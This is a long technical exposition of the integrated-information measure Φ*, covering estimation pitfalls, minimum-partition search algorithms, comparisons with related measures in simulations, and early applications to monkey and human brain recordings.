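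The peak value of Φ* across lags is too high on average, because it is the highest of several noisy estimates, and the best lag may differ between the sessions being compared. Fixing the lag in advance or reporting the whole curve avoids both problems. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) used a similar peak for a related measure, ΦR. The study grouped neural activity into time windows of seven widths, from 1 to 64 milliseconds, and kept the width that gave the highest value in each session. IIT offers a justification for this, since it assigns a system the time scale at which its integrated information is greatest. Anyone who reports the peak should run the same search on the shuffled control.

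### Randomness

A system that never changes state has a Φ* of zero, however strongly its elements are connected. Suppose two elements copy each other's last output without error. If they start at 00, they stay there. Because the past state is always certain, I is zero, and so is Φ*. The 2008 Φ of the same system is 2 bits, because it is calculated from what would follow each of the four possible states.

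The system is frozen in the same way if it starts from 11. If it starts from 01, it alternates between 01 and 10, so the present state gives 1 bit of information about the past. But each element also alternates and gives that same bit by itself, so Φ* is again zero (and ΦE is −1). Φ* reaches 2 bits only if the investigator starts the system equally often from each of the four states and pools the runs. Nilsen and colleagues sampled their noiseless networks this way.

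A little noise has the same effect, given enough time. If each element makes one error in a million steps, the system eventually visits all four states equally often, and Φ* is very nearly 2 bits, compared with 0 if there are no errors. In practice, nobody could distinguish these two systems from a recording of 3,000 steps, because about 99.4% of such recordings of the noisy system would contain no errors. A low Φ* from a system that hardly changes state therefore doesn't rule out strong connections.

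One can spot this situation in discrete data by counting the states the system visits and checking whether the same state is ever followed by different ones. For nonlinear deterministic systems, Barrett and Mediano mention a separate approach that measures integration from the number of dimensions in the set of states the system settles into. Barrett and Seth did not consider the restriction to noisy systems a major limitation, because most complex biological systems have some randomness, especially in their interactions with their environment.

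### What the recording leaves out

Suppose a hidden element H is a fresh coin toss at every step. A copies H one step later, and B copies H two steps later. B's state always matches A's previous state, so a recording of A and B is identical to one from a system in which B copies A. Φ* is 1 bit, although A and B have no effect on each other.

An unrecorded element can also hide integration. Suppose A and H are independent coin tosses at each step, and B fires if exactly one of them fired at the previous step. If H isn't recorded, B looks like another coin toss, independent of A, and Φ* is zero. If H is recorded and each element is treated as its own part, Φ* is 1 bit. Unrecorded input that makes the recorded elements correlated also lowers Φ*, but by less, as the correlated noise did in the linear model of two elements.

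In *Complexity as Causal Information Integration*, Langer and Ay (2020) propose a measure that allows for one kind of hidden driver. Like several other measures, it compares the real system with the most similar model in which the elements don't influence each other, but this model may include a hidden variable that affects all the elements at once. Such a model perfectly fits the two unconnected bits that a common disturbance flips together, so the measure is zero, where Φ* was about 0.47 bits. The measure would not correct the example in which A and B copy H at different delays, because A's past predicts B's present there, which the model rules out.

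In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied networks of four binary units with one unit unrecorded. They proved that networks could produce exactly the same one-step data even when their φ, the system-level measure in IIT, differed by up to 1.13 bits. However much data is collected, any valid 95% interval for φ must be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, when the highest possible value is 1.21. Φ* avoids this ambiguity only because it describes the activity of the recorded elements and not the wiring of the whole system. In a larger network with two hidden units, He and colleagues found that setting one hidden unit once could distinguish systems that no amount of observation could. Stimulation would also resolve the example with two delays, since forcing A to fire would leave B unchanged.

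Recording too slowly can also hide integration. If two elements copy each other every 10 milliseconds, sampling them every 20 has the same effect as a lag of two steps, and Φ* is zero. Functional MRI typically takes an image every second or two, so it could not detect integration like the monkey's, which peaked at 20 milliseconds.

Most brain signals also average over many neurons. If two neurons copy each other's previous state, an electrode above them detects only how many are firing, and that number doesn't change when they swap states. In the recording, the integration between them therefore appears as a single element's dependence on its own past.

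When electrodes pick up overlapping groups of neurons, Φ* can instead be too high. For example, suppose two independent sources each have a variance of 1. One has a correlation of 0.9 with its previous value, and the other is uncorrelated with its past. Each of two electrodes picks up one source at full strength and the other at half strength. The sources have a Φ* of zero, but the electrode signals have a Φ* of 0.515 nats, well over half of the 0.830 nats of information in the whole system. This is a practical case of Barrett and Seth's earlier observation that integrated information changes with the choice of coordinates. Subtracting the signals of neighbouring electrodes, as Oizumi and colleagues did to reduce artefacts, removes any signal that both pick up equally.

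### Time steps and inputs in a trained network

In an artificial neural network, an investigator can record every unit exactly, so no unit has to go unobserved. But they have to decide what counts as a time step. A recurrent network updates its state repeatedly, and each update is a natural step. The choice is less clear for large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers containing attention heads, units that draw information from earlier tokens.

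In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) note that time can be defined in several ways in language models, and they treat each generated token as one time step. They recorded the overall size of each attention head's output across responses of 100 tokens and analysed it with a different measure from Φ*. With the same time step, Φ* would count only the influence that carries over to the next token. A head also influences heads in later layers while the model is processing the same token, but this would appear only as a correlation between simultaneous states. Treating each layer as a step would capture this influence, but past and present would then consist of different units, so no part would have a past of its own.

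The network's weights, or connection strengths, change throughout training, so a recording made during training is not stationary. The investigator therefore has to use a saved copy with fixed weights. Such a copy is deterministic except for any random choice of the next token. If the program always chooses the most likely token, the same prompt always produces the same response, and all the variation comes from the choice of prompts.

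This gives the investigator a great deal of control over Φ*. Suppose the inputs set units A and B afresh at every step, and a third unit fires if both A and B have just fired. With each unit as its own part, the same network has these values:

| Inputs | Φ* (bits) |
|---|---|
| A and B never fire | 0 |
| A and B each fire 5% of the time, independently | 0.025 |
| A and B each fire half the time, independently | 0.811 |
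| A and B always fire together, half the time | 1 |

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) describe synergy as highly sensitive to the specific input signals. A trained network's Φ* value is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the inputs.

Mixing several kinds of input can have the same effect as drift. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used prompts from six categories, from grammar correction to creative writing. If two unconnected heads both had low activity during one kind of task and high activity during another, pooling the data from both tasks would produce a positive Φ*, just as pooling the two halves of the drifting recording did. Calculating Φ* separately for each kind of task would avoid this.

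The text can act as a hidden driver. If one head responds to the current token and another to the token before it, the second will seem to copy the first. Replacing the text with random tokens would not remove the effect, because H was random too. However, an investigator can overwrite the first head's output and see whether the second's changes. This test is much harder to do in a brain.

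## How should the system be divided into parts?

Computing Φ* requires choosing a partition, because the decoder's model depends on which elements belong to the same part. In the earlier example of two unconnected copying pairs, now with each copy wrong one time in ten, the four elements together carry 2.124 bits of information about their past. Φ* is 0 for a cut between the pairs, 1.062 bits for a cut that separates one element from the other three, and 2.124 bits for a cut that splits both pairs.

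IIT divides the system at the minimum information partition (MIP), which Balduzzi and Tononi describe as the system's informational "weakest link". Oizumi and colleagues defined Φ* for any partition the investigator supplies, and left the problem of finding the MIP unsolved.

### Counting the cuts

A system of n elements has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 bipartitions. Partitions into any number of parts are far more numerous.

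| Elements | Bipartitions | Bipartitions into equal halves | Partitions of every kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127 | 35 | 4,139 |
| 20 | 524,287 | 92,378 | 5.2 × 10¹³ |
| 64 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁶⁵ |

A computer that tested a million bipartitions per second would take about half a second to test all the bipartitions of 20 elements. For 64 elements, the number of channels in the monkey recordings, it would take about 290,000 years.

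Most searches cover only bipartitions. Kitazono and colleagues point out that this is enough to find the smallest information loss for ΦH, because a finer division always loses more. The argument fails if the investigator normalises the losses by dividing each one by a factor that depends on the cut.

### Why small parts need a correction

Normalisation is meant to stop the search from cutting off a single element, which nearly always loses little information. In the uniform network from the 2011 simulations, ΦE is 0.0362 nats when one element is separated and 0.0795 nats when the network is split in half. Φ* would have nearly the same values. No element of this network is more separate than any other, so the lower value reflects only the size of the part.

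Balduzzi and Tononi divide each loss by the product of the lowest entropy among the parts and the number of parts minus one. In the uniform network, one element has an entropy of 1.44 nats and half the network has 5.76, so the normalised losses are 0.0251 for separating a single element and 0.0138 for cutting the network into halves. The cut into halves now has the lower normalised loss, so ΦE is the loss for that cut before normalisation, 0.0795 nats.

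Oizumi and colleagues warn against this rule for continuous variables, whose entropy can be negative. If the elements of the uniform network were voltages, half the network would have an entropy of 5.76 nats when measured in millivolts and −21.87 nats in volts. Dividing by a negative entropy reverses the order of the losses, so in volts the search would select, among cuts into halves, the one with the largest loss. Changing the unit would therefore change which cut is chosen, even though Φ* across any given cut stays the same.

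IIT dropped normalisation in version 3.0 and restored it in a different form in 4.0. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) describes the current rule, which divides the loss by the number of possible connections between the parts. For eight elements, that number is 14 when one element is separated from the rest and 32 when the system is split into equal halves. The number cannot be negative and does not depend on units, so the rule would be workable for Φ*. In the uniform network, the rule still favours the halves, but only narrowly, with 0.00248 nats per possible connection for the halves and 0.00258 for the single-element split. Oizumi and colleagues doubted that any theoretical principle could settle which scheme is best.

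Version 4.0 also considers cuts that sever connections in only one direction. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) gives the computational complexity of this search as on the order of n factorial, which is about 40,000 for eight elements and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty.

### Two cuts that nearly tie

Barrett and Seth traced the jumping estimates for one of their small-world rings to a weakness in this procedure, which selects a cut by its normalised loss but reports the loss before division. The network had two cuts that were almost equally good:

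| Cut | Normalised loss | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The true minimum | 0.0213 | 0.1266 |
| An uneven cut | 0.0218 | 0.0966 |

The normalised losses differ by about 2%, so sampling error can easily reverse their order, but the unnormalised losses differ by 24%. With 3,000 data points, six of ten estimates were near the true ΦE and four were near the lower value. Increasing the data to 10,000 points did not help, as only four of ten estimates were near the true ΦE.

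In an experiment, such a jump could be mistaken for a change in the brain when only the selected cut had changed. According to *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026), the current IIT, like the 2011 measures, selects the cut by a normalised value and reports the unnormalised one, so a small change in a system could make its Φ jump too.

Barrett and Seth considered two remedies and rejected both. Selecting the cut by the unnormalised loss would again favour lopsided cuts, whose losses are trivially small. Reporting the normalised loss would remove the jump, but the result would be a ratio, not an amount of information. An investigator can at least list the cuts that come close to the minimum and check whether two recordings still differ when the same cut is applied to both.

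### Choosing the partition in advance

The atomic partition makes every element a separate part, so it needs no search. Oizumi and colleagues used it for their 64 channels, and *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states* used it for neural activity grouped into 100 subsets. Both describe the result as an upper bound on Φ* because the decoder ignores every interaction in the system.

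No partition gives a higher ΦH than the atomic partition, but Φ* has exceptions. Suppose two independent bits, D and E, each flip one time in ten, and a system stores each bit twice, in elements D1, D2, E1 and E2. With the atomic partition, the decoder counts both bits twice. An exponent of ½ corrects both errors, so Φ* is 0. If a cut instead separates D1 from the other three elements, the decoder counts D twice but E only once. No single exponent suits both bits, and Φ* is 0.07 bits. Electrodes rarely duplicate one another this exactly, so the atomic value will usually be higher.

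More seriously, the atomic partition cannot show whether a system consists of separate pieces. It gives the two unconnected copying pairs 2.124 bits, the highest value the bounds allow. A fall in the atomic Φ* of a brain recording may therefore reflect weaker interaction between neighbouring electrodes rather than a loss of integration across the brain.

Mediano and colleagues searched only the bipartitions into equal halves, which they could compare without normalisation. The number of these bipartitions grows exponentially, roughly quadrupling with every two elements added, although they state that the computation required grows with the square of the number of elements. For 64 elements, equal halves still make up a tenth of all bipartitions. Searching only equal halves can also miss a natural division. If three of eight elements have no connection to the other five, every cut into halves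 splits at least one of the two groups, and the system can appear integrated when it is not.

### Queyranne's algorithm

In 1998 the mathematician Maurice Queyranne published an algorithm that finds the best bipartition without testing them all. Hidaka and Oizumi (2018), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, applied it to the MIP. The algorithm requires the loss to be submodular, a property similar to diminishing returns. Write f(S) for the information lost by cutting a set of elements S from the rest. The loss is submodular if adding an element u to S raises f at least as much as adding it to any larger set T that contains S:

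f(S ∪ {u}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {u}) − f(T)

Entropy is submodular because adding u to a set raises the entropy by the uncertainty about u that remains once the set is known, and knowing more elements cannot increase that uncertainty. The mutual information between the two sides of a cut is the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of the whole. The first two terms are submodular and the third is the same for every cut, so the mutual information is submodular too.

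The algorithm works as follows.

1. Start a group with any element.
2. For each element u outside the group, calculate f(group with u) − f(u alone). Add the element with the lowest result, and repeat until every element has joined.
3. Record the cut that separates the last element from all the others. If the loss is submodular, no other cut that separates the last two elements from each other loses less.
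4. Merge the last two elements into one, and start again from step 1. Stop when only one element remains.
5. The best of the recorded cuts is the MIP.

This works because if the MIP separates the last two elements, the cut recorded in step 3 is just as good. If the MIP keeps them together, merging them does not rule it out.

In the system of two copying pairs, A–B and C–D, suppose the algorithm starts with A. The result for B is 0 − 1.062 = −1.062, and for C or D it is 2.124 − 1.062 = 1.062, so B joins first. C and D then tie. If D comes last, the algorithm records the cut between D and the rest, which has a loss of 1.062 bits, and merges C with D. In the second round, B again joins A first, and the algorithm records the cut between A–B and the merged pair. This cut is the MIP because its loss is 0.

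For 64 elements, the algorithm evaluates the loss 87,423 times instead of 9.2 × 10¹⁸. Using mutual information and Gaussian data, Hidaka and Oizumi found the MIP of 40 elements in about a second, compared with an estimated 123 days for an exhaustive search. A system of 1,000 elements took 2.7 hours. They also extended the algorithm to more than two parts, but the amount of computation is on the order of n⁶ for three parts, compared with n³ for two.

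### Is the search accurate for Φ*?

The algorithm is exact for mutual information. Kitazono and colleagues tested it on two measures that are not submodular, ΦH and geometric integrated information, and did not normalise either. Geometric integrated information removes the influence of the parts on each other over time but keeps their correlations at a single moment.

The first tests used simulated networks of 14 elements, which are small enough to check all 8,191 bipartitions. For ΦH, the algorithm found the MIP in all 400 networks. For geometric integrated information, it found the MIP in every randomly connected network and in 97% of those made of two unconnected halves. When it missed, it chose the second- or third-best cut, so the error in the value was small, but the cut isolated a single element instead of separating the halves. On 100 random sets of 14 electrodes from a monkey's cortex,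 the algorithm found the MIP every time for both measures.

The correct answer is not known for larger systems, so Kitazono and colleagues compared the algorithm with a random search that gradually concentrates on cuts with low losses. The two methods agreed in every simulated network, with 50 elements for ΦH and 20 for geometric integrated information. They also agreed on ΦH in all fifteen one-minute recordings from 64 channels. The methods work so differently that they are unlikely to have made the same mistakes. For 100 elements, the algorithm needs about 197 seconds with ΦH and, according to the fitted curve, more than two days with geometric integrated information.

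Neither study tested Φ*, and the system that stores two bits twice proves that Φ* is not submodular. An equivalent form of the condition is

f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T)

Let S be D1 and E1, and let T be D1 and E2. Cutting off either set leaves two parts with identical contents, so both losses are 0. The union of S and T is D1, E1 and E2, and their intersection is D1. Cutting off either the union or the intersection loses 0.07 bits, so the condition would require 0 + 0 to be at least 0.07 + 0.07, or 0.14.

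Queyranne's algorithm is therefore not guaranteed to work for Φ*, although it may work as well as it does for ΦH. Kitazono and colleagues recommend that investigators compare the algorithm with an exhaustive search on small random subsets of their own data, and then with the random search on larger subsets. This check would suit Φ*.

Dividing the losses by entropy destroys submodularity, even for mutual information, so the algorithm may fail if the losses are normalised. Without normalisation, the algorithm speeds up the search but does not remove the bias towards lopsided cuts. The cut it finds may isolate one element, as the true minimum does in the uniform network.

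### Candidate cuts from clustering

Another approach is to use a clustering method to choose the partition. Toker and Sommer (2016), in *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition*, used the partition with the highest modularity, meaning the one whose groups have the most internal connections relative to chance. In a detection task on simulated data, they could calculate integrated information quickly and reliably across both this partition and the atomic partition.

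*Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) uses spectral clustering, which groups elements using the eigenvectors of a matrix of their correlations. The clustering produces a short list of candidate cuts, and the one with the lowest geometric integrated information is the estimate of the minimum information partition (MIP). Mediano and colleagues report that such methods can handle networks with hundreds of elements.

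Kitazono and colleagues object that the quantity used for clustering may differ considerably from Φ. The difference could be large for Φ*, which is low between parts that nearly duplicate each other. Clustering keeps such strongly correlated parts together, so the weakest link as measured by Φ* may lie inside a cluster. Clustering could also miss the strong link in a copying pair, whose members are uncorrelated at any one moment, unless it uses correlations across time.

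### Finding the most integrated subset

Even the correct MIP can give a misleading value for a whole recording. If one electrode records only independent noise, cutting it off loses no information, so the system's Φ* is 0 however well the others are integrated. Proponents of IIT therefore look for the complex, the subset of elements with the highest integrated information across its own MIP, and consider it the physical location of consciousness. An exhaustive search for the complex among 64 elements would cover about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets and 1.7 × 10³⁰ bipartitions.

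Because Queyranne's algorithm cannot find the complex directly, Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2020) apply it repeatedly in *Efficient search for informational cores in complex systems*. Their method divides the whole system at its MIP, then divides each piece at its own MIP until only single elements remain. This takes n − 1 divisions, or 63 for 64 elements, and the complex is either the whole system or one of the pieces produced along the way.

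The method is exact for mutual information, because a subset with elements on both sides of the system's MIP cannot share more information across that cut than the whole system does. The subset's minimum is therefore no higher than the system's, and any subset that is more integrated than the whole must lie entirely on one side. With Φ*, however, a subset can lose more information across a cut than the whole system does. In the system that stores two bits twice, the cut between D1, E1 and D2, E2 loses no information, but removing E2 raises the loss to 0.07 bits.

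Some recent brain studies define the complex by the strength of connections instead. *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep* adds up the connection weights across a cut in each direction and takes the smaller total, which is zero if all the connections run one way. The complex is a subnetwork that no cut can divide without severing strong connections in both directions. *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness* uses the same approach and describes strongly connected cores nested inside weaker ones. Software for this search is public, but it takes a table of connection strengths as input and does not calculate Φ*.

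### Software for Φ*

The *Practical PHI Toolbox* calculates Φ* and geometric integrated information, and includes code for finding the MIP. Shohei Hidaka wrote its implementation of Queyranne's algorithm. Nilsen and colleagues could search every bipartition because their largest networks had only 31. They normalised the losses by entropy and did not search each network for a more integrated subset.

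The toolbox is separate from *PyPhi*, a Python package that calculates IIT's own Φ and therefore needs a system's full transition table. Nilsen and colleagues put PyPhi's practical limit at about 10 to 12 binary elements, unless the investigator can make special assumptions about the system.

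## How does phi-star compare with other measures in simulation?

Φ*, ΦE, ΦH and several other measures derive from the 2008 Φ. They differ mainly in what separate parts of a system may have in common under each measure. To find out how much this difference matters, Mediano and colleagues calculated six measures on the same simulated networks.

### Three other measures

Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari proposed geometric integrated information, ΦG, in 2015. It is the smallest divergence between the system's real behaviour, p, and any model, q, in which the parts do not influence each other:

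ΦG = min D(p‖q), where q(a₁|x₀) = q(a₁|a₀) and q(b₁|x₀) = q(b₁|b₀)

In these models, each part's present depends only on its own past, but the present states of the parts may still correlate. ΦG is therefore zero for the two unconnected bits that a common disturbance flips together, where Φ* was about 0.47 bits. But ΦG has no closed formula, even for Gaussian data, so a computer has to search for the best model. *Geometry of Information Integration* (2017) describes Φ* in the same terms, as the smallest divergence from the real distribution to a point on the curve formed by the decoder's models, with β as its only coordinate.

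Integrated synergy, ψ, which Griffith proposed in 2014, is the information about the present that the pasts of the parts provide only in combination. To calculate it, one subtracts everything the parts provide separately, counting only once what they both provide. Researchers do not agree on how to measure that overlap. For Gaussian systems, Mediano and colleagues subtracted just the larger of the two contributions:

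ψ = I(X₀;X₁) − max [I(A₀;X₁), I(B₀;X₁)]

This formula counts the weaker part's information about its own future as synergy. For example, two unconnected elements that each keep half their last value and add fresh noise have a ψ of 0.144 nats, even though Φ*, ΦG and causal density are all zero.

Causal density, CD, is the average information transferred from one part to another. For two parts,

CD = ½ [I(A₀;B₁|B₀) + I(B₀;A₁|A₀)]

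The first term, called the transfer entropy from A to B, is the information that A's past provides about B's present when B's past is already known. Nearest-neighbour methods can estimate CD from continuous data of any distribution, but not Φ*, ΦG or ψ.

### Two elements with correlated noise

Mediano and colleagues began with the model of two elements that feed each other. These are the exact values, in nats, with connections of 0.4:

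| Noise correlation | Φ* | ΦG | ψ | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.147 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.106 |
| 0.4 | 0.051 | 0.206 | 0.107 | 0.077 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.206 | 0.033 | 0.030 |

As the noise correlation approaches 1, the elements become copies of each other, so a measure of integration should approach zero. Φ*, ψ and CD do, and they also rise with connection strength. ΦG stays constant because the disconnected model can have the same noise correlation as the real system, so the correlation cancels out. But at a correlation of exactly 1, each element's past alone predicts its present just as well as both pasts together do, and ΦG drops abruptly to zero. An anonymous reviewer told Mediano and colleagues that ΦG does fall with noise correlation in discrete systems.

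### Networks of eight elements

The larger networks followed the same kind of linear model with Gaussian noise. For every measure, Mediano and colleagues searched only the cuts that divide a network into two equal halves.

They first varied the connection strengths and noise correlation of the best variable-strength network from Barrett and Seth's genetic search. Φ*, ψ and CD again rose with connection strength. As noise correlation increased, Φ* and CD fell, though less steeply than in the two-element model, while ψ and ΦG rose slightly. ΦH grew without limit, and ΦE stayed positive.

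Next they compared six differently wired networks with independent noise. They scaled the connections so that the largest absolute eigenvalue of every network was 0.9, which makes the slowest pattern of activity die away at the same rate in each. The table ranks the networks, with 1 as the highest. I is the information of the whole, and the last column ranks the networks by small-world index, which is high when a network combines tight local clusters with short paths between elements.

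| Network | I | Φ* | ΦG | ψ | CD | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Evolved, variable strengths | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Evolved, fixed strengths | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-way ring with shortcuts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Two-way ring | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fully connected | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

ΦE gives the same order as Φ*, and ΦH the same order as CD.

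The agreement is less encouraging than it looks, because ΦG and ψ rank the networks exactly as plain I does, and the ranks for Φ* have a correlation of 0.77 with those for I. The scaling probably explains much of this. In the one-way ring, all eight eigenvalues have an absolute value of 0.9, so every pattern of activity dies away slowly, and the present state carries 6.64 nats of information about the past. In the fully connected network, only one pattern lasts. The other seven have eigenvalues with absolute values of about 0.13 and vanish almost at once, which leaves 0.89 nats. The ring's Φ* is 1.66 nats, more than all the information in the fully connected network. The test therefore shows that a ring retains a lot of information at this scaling, but it is weaker evidence of how well each measure detects integration.

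Mediano and colleagues had expected the two evolved networks and the ring with shortcuts to rank highest, because their structure is more complex. They report a correlation of about −0.4 between the small-world ranking and the rankings by I, ΦG, Φ* and ψ, and conclude that structurally more complex networks integrate less information. But their published rankings give a correlation of 0.03 for Φ* and −0.2 for the other three. With six networks, none of these values is distinguishable from zero, so it is safer to conclude that Φ* did not track small-world structure.

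### Random networks

Mediano and colleagues also generated random networks, scaled them in the same way, and averaged each measure over 50 networks for each combination of connection density and noise correlation. In these networks, Φ* *rose* with noise correlation, as did ΦH and I, while ΦE, ψ and CD fell. ΦG rose moderately with noise correlation and sharply with density.

They do not explain why Φ* changed direction. One possible reason is that Φ* is a part of I, so it could have risen with I even if the integrated share, Φ*/I, did not grow. In the two-element model and the evolved network, I did not depend on noise correlation, but in the random networks it increased with it. Reporting both Φ* and Φ*/I would help to separate changes in I from changes in the integrated share. This matters for brain recordings, where a change in common input could raise or lower Φ* while the connections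 stay the same.

Every measure except ΦG was highest at an intermediate density. Very sparse networks have little to integrate, and in dense ones the scaling makes each connection weak. When Mediano and colleagues plotted the measures against the average correlation between elements, Φ*, ψ, ΦG and CD peaked at intermediate correlations, whereas ΦH mostly rose and ΦE mostly fell. They consider such a peak necessary but not sufficient for a measure of dynamical complexity, meaning that a system acts as a whole while its parts keep some independence. No two measures agreed in all the analyses. Mediano and colleagues recommended developing Φ*, ψ and CD further, described ΦE as erratic, and found that ΦH mostly reflected correlated noise.

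### Is Φ* an approximation of Φ?

Mediano and colleagues advise caution in treating any of these measures as an approximation of the Φ in IIT 2.0 or 3.0. Measures that move in opposite directions when the noise changes can't all be good approximations of the same quantity. Φ* also changes with the noise a system receives, because it describes the system's actual behaviour, whereas IIT's Φ describes what the system's mechanisms could do.

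Nilsen and colleagues tested Φ* directly against the Φ of IIT 3.0 on small binary networks, and their results support caution about using one as a stand-in for the other. Φ* was a rough guide to Φ for groups of networks but not for individual networks. The networks also had only three to six elements, so the results may not hold for a system as large as a brain.

### Tegmark's classification

Tegmark classified measures by four choices: five ways to approximate the system by separate parts, four options for which probability distributions to compare, three for what to treat as known about the current state, and seven ways to measure the difference between the distributions. This gives 420 combinations, but most give measures that are zero, undefined or identical to others. He judged seven attractive, including Φ* and ΦH. ΦG and ψ are outside the scheme, which covers only measures that compare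 the whole with a product of its parts.

Φ* and ΦH differ only in the last choice, where ΦH uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Φ* uses the loss from mismatched decoding. Tegmark found no major drawback in Φ*, since it is never negative, stays finite for large systems and vanishes when the parts are separate. He gave it full marks for interpretability and ease of computation, though Mediano and colleagues consider it less interpretable because it does not reduce to entropies and mutual informations. The shortcomings Tegmark lists matter only to some researchers. Φ* gives an average rather than a value for each state, and it does not vanish when influence runs in only one direction.

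The last of these matters to IIT, which holds that a system must both affect itself and be affected by itself. Tegmark's proposals calculate integration forwards and backwards in time and take the smaller value, which is zero for one-way influence. When two subsystems simply exchange states, Φ* is about twice as large as his φ2.5, a hybrid of the measures in IIT 2.0 and 3.0.

Tegmark also compared Φ* with ΦH on 3,000 random probability distributions. The values were close, Φ* never exceeded ΦH, and fixing β at 1 made no perceptible difference. Φ* cannot exceed ΦH in any stationary system. At β = 1, the decoding loss equals ΦH minus a divergence between the real distribution of present states and the one the decoder predicts, and optimising β can only reduce the loss further. The two values are not always close, however. In the two-element model with a noise correlation of 0.8, ΦH is about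 a hundred times as large as Φ*, and the best β is far from 1. Tegmark noted that real recordings can also behave this way when correlated noise outweighs the influence between parts.

He left open whether correlated noise should count as integration. It could be excluded because nothing passes between the parts, or included because shared information flows into both and links them. If it should count, there is less reason to prefer Φ* to ΦH.

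### Splitting integration into synergy, redundancy and transfer

Integrated information decomposition is one way to explain the disagreements. *Beyond integrated information* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2019) divides the information between the past and present of a system with two parts, A and B, into 16 pieces, called atoms. Information in the past can be redundant (both parts hold it), unique to A, unique to B, or synergistic (only the two together hold it). The same four possibilities apply to the present, and each atom pairs one possibility for the past with one for the present. For instance, information that was unique to A in the past and is unique to B in the present has been transferred.

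They illustrate the atoms with three two-bit systems. The copying system is the earlier one-way system, in which B copies A's coin tosses. In the matching system, A records whether the two previous bits differed, and B is a fresh toss. In the parity system, both bits are random at every step, except that they match if they matched at the previous step and differ otherwise. Each system has 1 bit of information about its past, in a different atom.

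| System | Where the information goes | ΦE | Φ* | ΦG | ψ | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Unique to A → unique to B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Matching | Synergy → unique to A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Parity | Synergy → synergy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Φ* is 1 bit in all three systems because no element carries information about its own past, so the decoder has nothing to use. Φ* therefore can't distinguish the three kinds of integration. ψ misses the transfer in the copying system because A's past provides that information by itself. ΦG and CD miss the parity system, where the past doesn't influence either bit separately.

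The decomposition also explains why ΦE can be negative. ΦE is the sum of all the synergy and transfer atoms, minus the atom for redundant information that stays redundant. This atom is subtracted because ΦE double counts redundant information, which is why the duplicated bit had a ΦE of −0.531. Adding the atom back gives a revised measure, ΦR, which is zero for the duplicated bit, as Φ* is. In the two-element model, ΦR also falls towards zero as the noise correlation rises, but it is larger than Φ*. With one common definition of redundancy, ΦR is 0.298 nats for independent noise and 0.063 nats at a correlation of 0.8.

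The correction can reverse a result. In *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues simulated activity across the human brain and varied the overall coupling between regions. At the coupling that best matches recordings from awake people, ΦE dropped sharply, often below zero, and ΦR peaked. Someone relying on ΦE would have concluded that the simulated brain was least integrated when it most resembled a waking one. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports a similar effect in coupled random walkers. Stronger coupling increased synergy but also made the walkers' positions more alike, and the added redundancy hid the increase in synergy.

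The decomposition has 16 atoms, but standard information theory and the earlier theory of synergy and redundancy provide only 15 equations for them. An investigator must add a definition of redundancy, and there is no consensus on which to use. *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (2025) extends an existing definition to several targets. *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation* (2026) avoids the choice by defining synergy first and deriving the rest from it. The atoms, and any measure built from them, such as ΦR, can therefore differ between studies of the same data. Φ* does not have this problem because it needs no definition of redundancy.

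These studies do not show which atoms make up Φ*. *DIPHINE* (2026) estimates all 16 atoms with a neural network and lists the integrated information of Oizumi and colleagues among the quantities recoverable from them, but does not demonstrate this for Φ*. A fixed sum of atoms is unlikely to work, because Φ* uses a single exponent for the whole system. Φ* is zero for the duplicated bit and for a pair of independent private bits, but it is 0.10 bits when each part holds one bit of each kind. If the atoms of independent pieces add up, as one would expect, any fixed sum that equals Φ* for each piece would give zero for the combination.

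## What has phi-star shown in brain recordings?

In real recordings, Φ* has had the properties its mathematics requires, but results conflict on whether it changes with consciousness. Few of the studies have used Φ* itself. Several of the best-known results come from ΦH, ΦG or ΦR, which can change in a different direction from Φ* in the same data.

### The first recordings, from an awake monkey

Oizumi and colleagues first applied Φ* to the monkey recordings described earlier, where Φ* peaked at a lag of about 20 milliseconds. They had implanted 128 electrodes on the surface of the left hemisphere in each of four macaques, but the published curves come from one awake animal.

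Φ* stayed within its bounds at every lag, but the older measures did not. ΦE was negative at short lags, and ΦH stayed large as the information of the whole, I, approached zero.

The formula guaranteed the result for Φ* in advance. The useful finding was that ΦE and ΦH fail on real brain signals as well as in constructed examples. The monkey was awake throughout, so the recording can't show whether Φ* changes with consciousness.

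### Seen and unseen faces

In *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*, Andrew Haun, Oizumi and others tested whether Φ* reflects what a person is seeing. Their six patients already had electrodes on the cortex for medical monitoring. In the main task, one eye was shown a face while the other was shown flashing coloured patterns, which often keep the face out of awareness. Patients were therefore aware of the same image on some trials but not on others. A second task used briefly flashed faces followed by visual noise, and a third used pictures with nothing to hide them.

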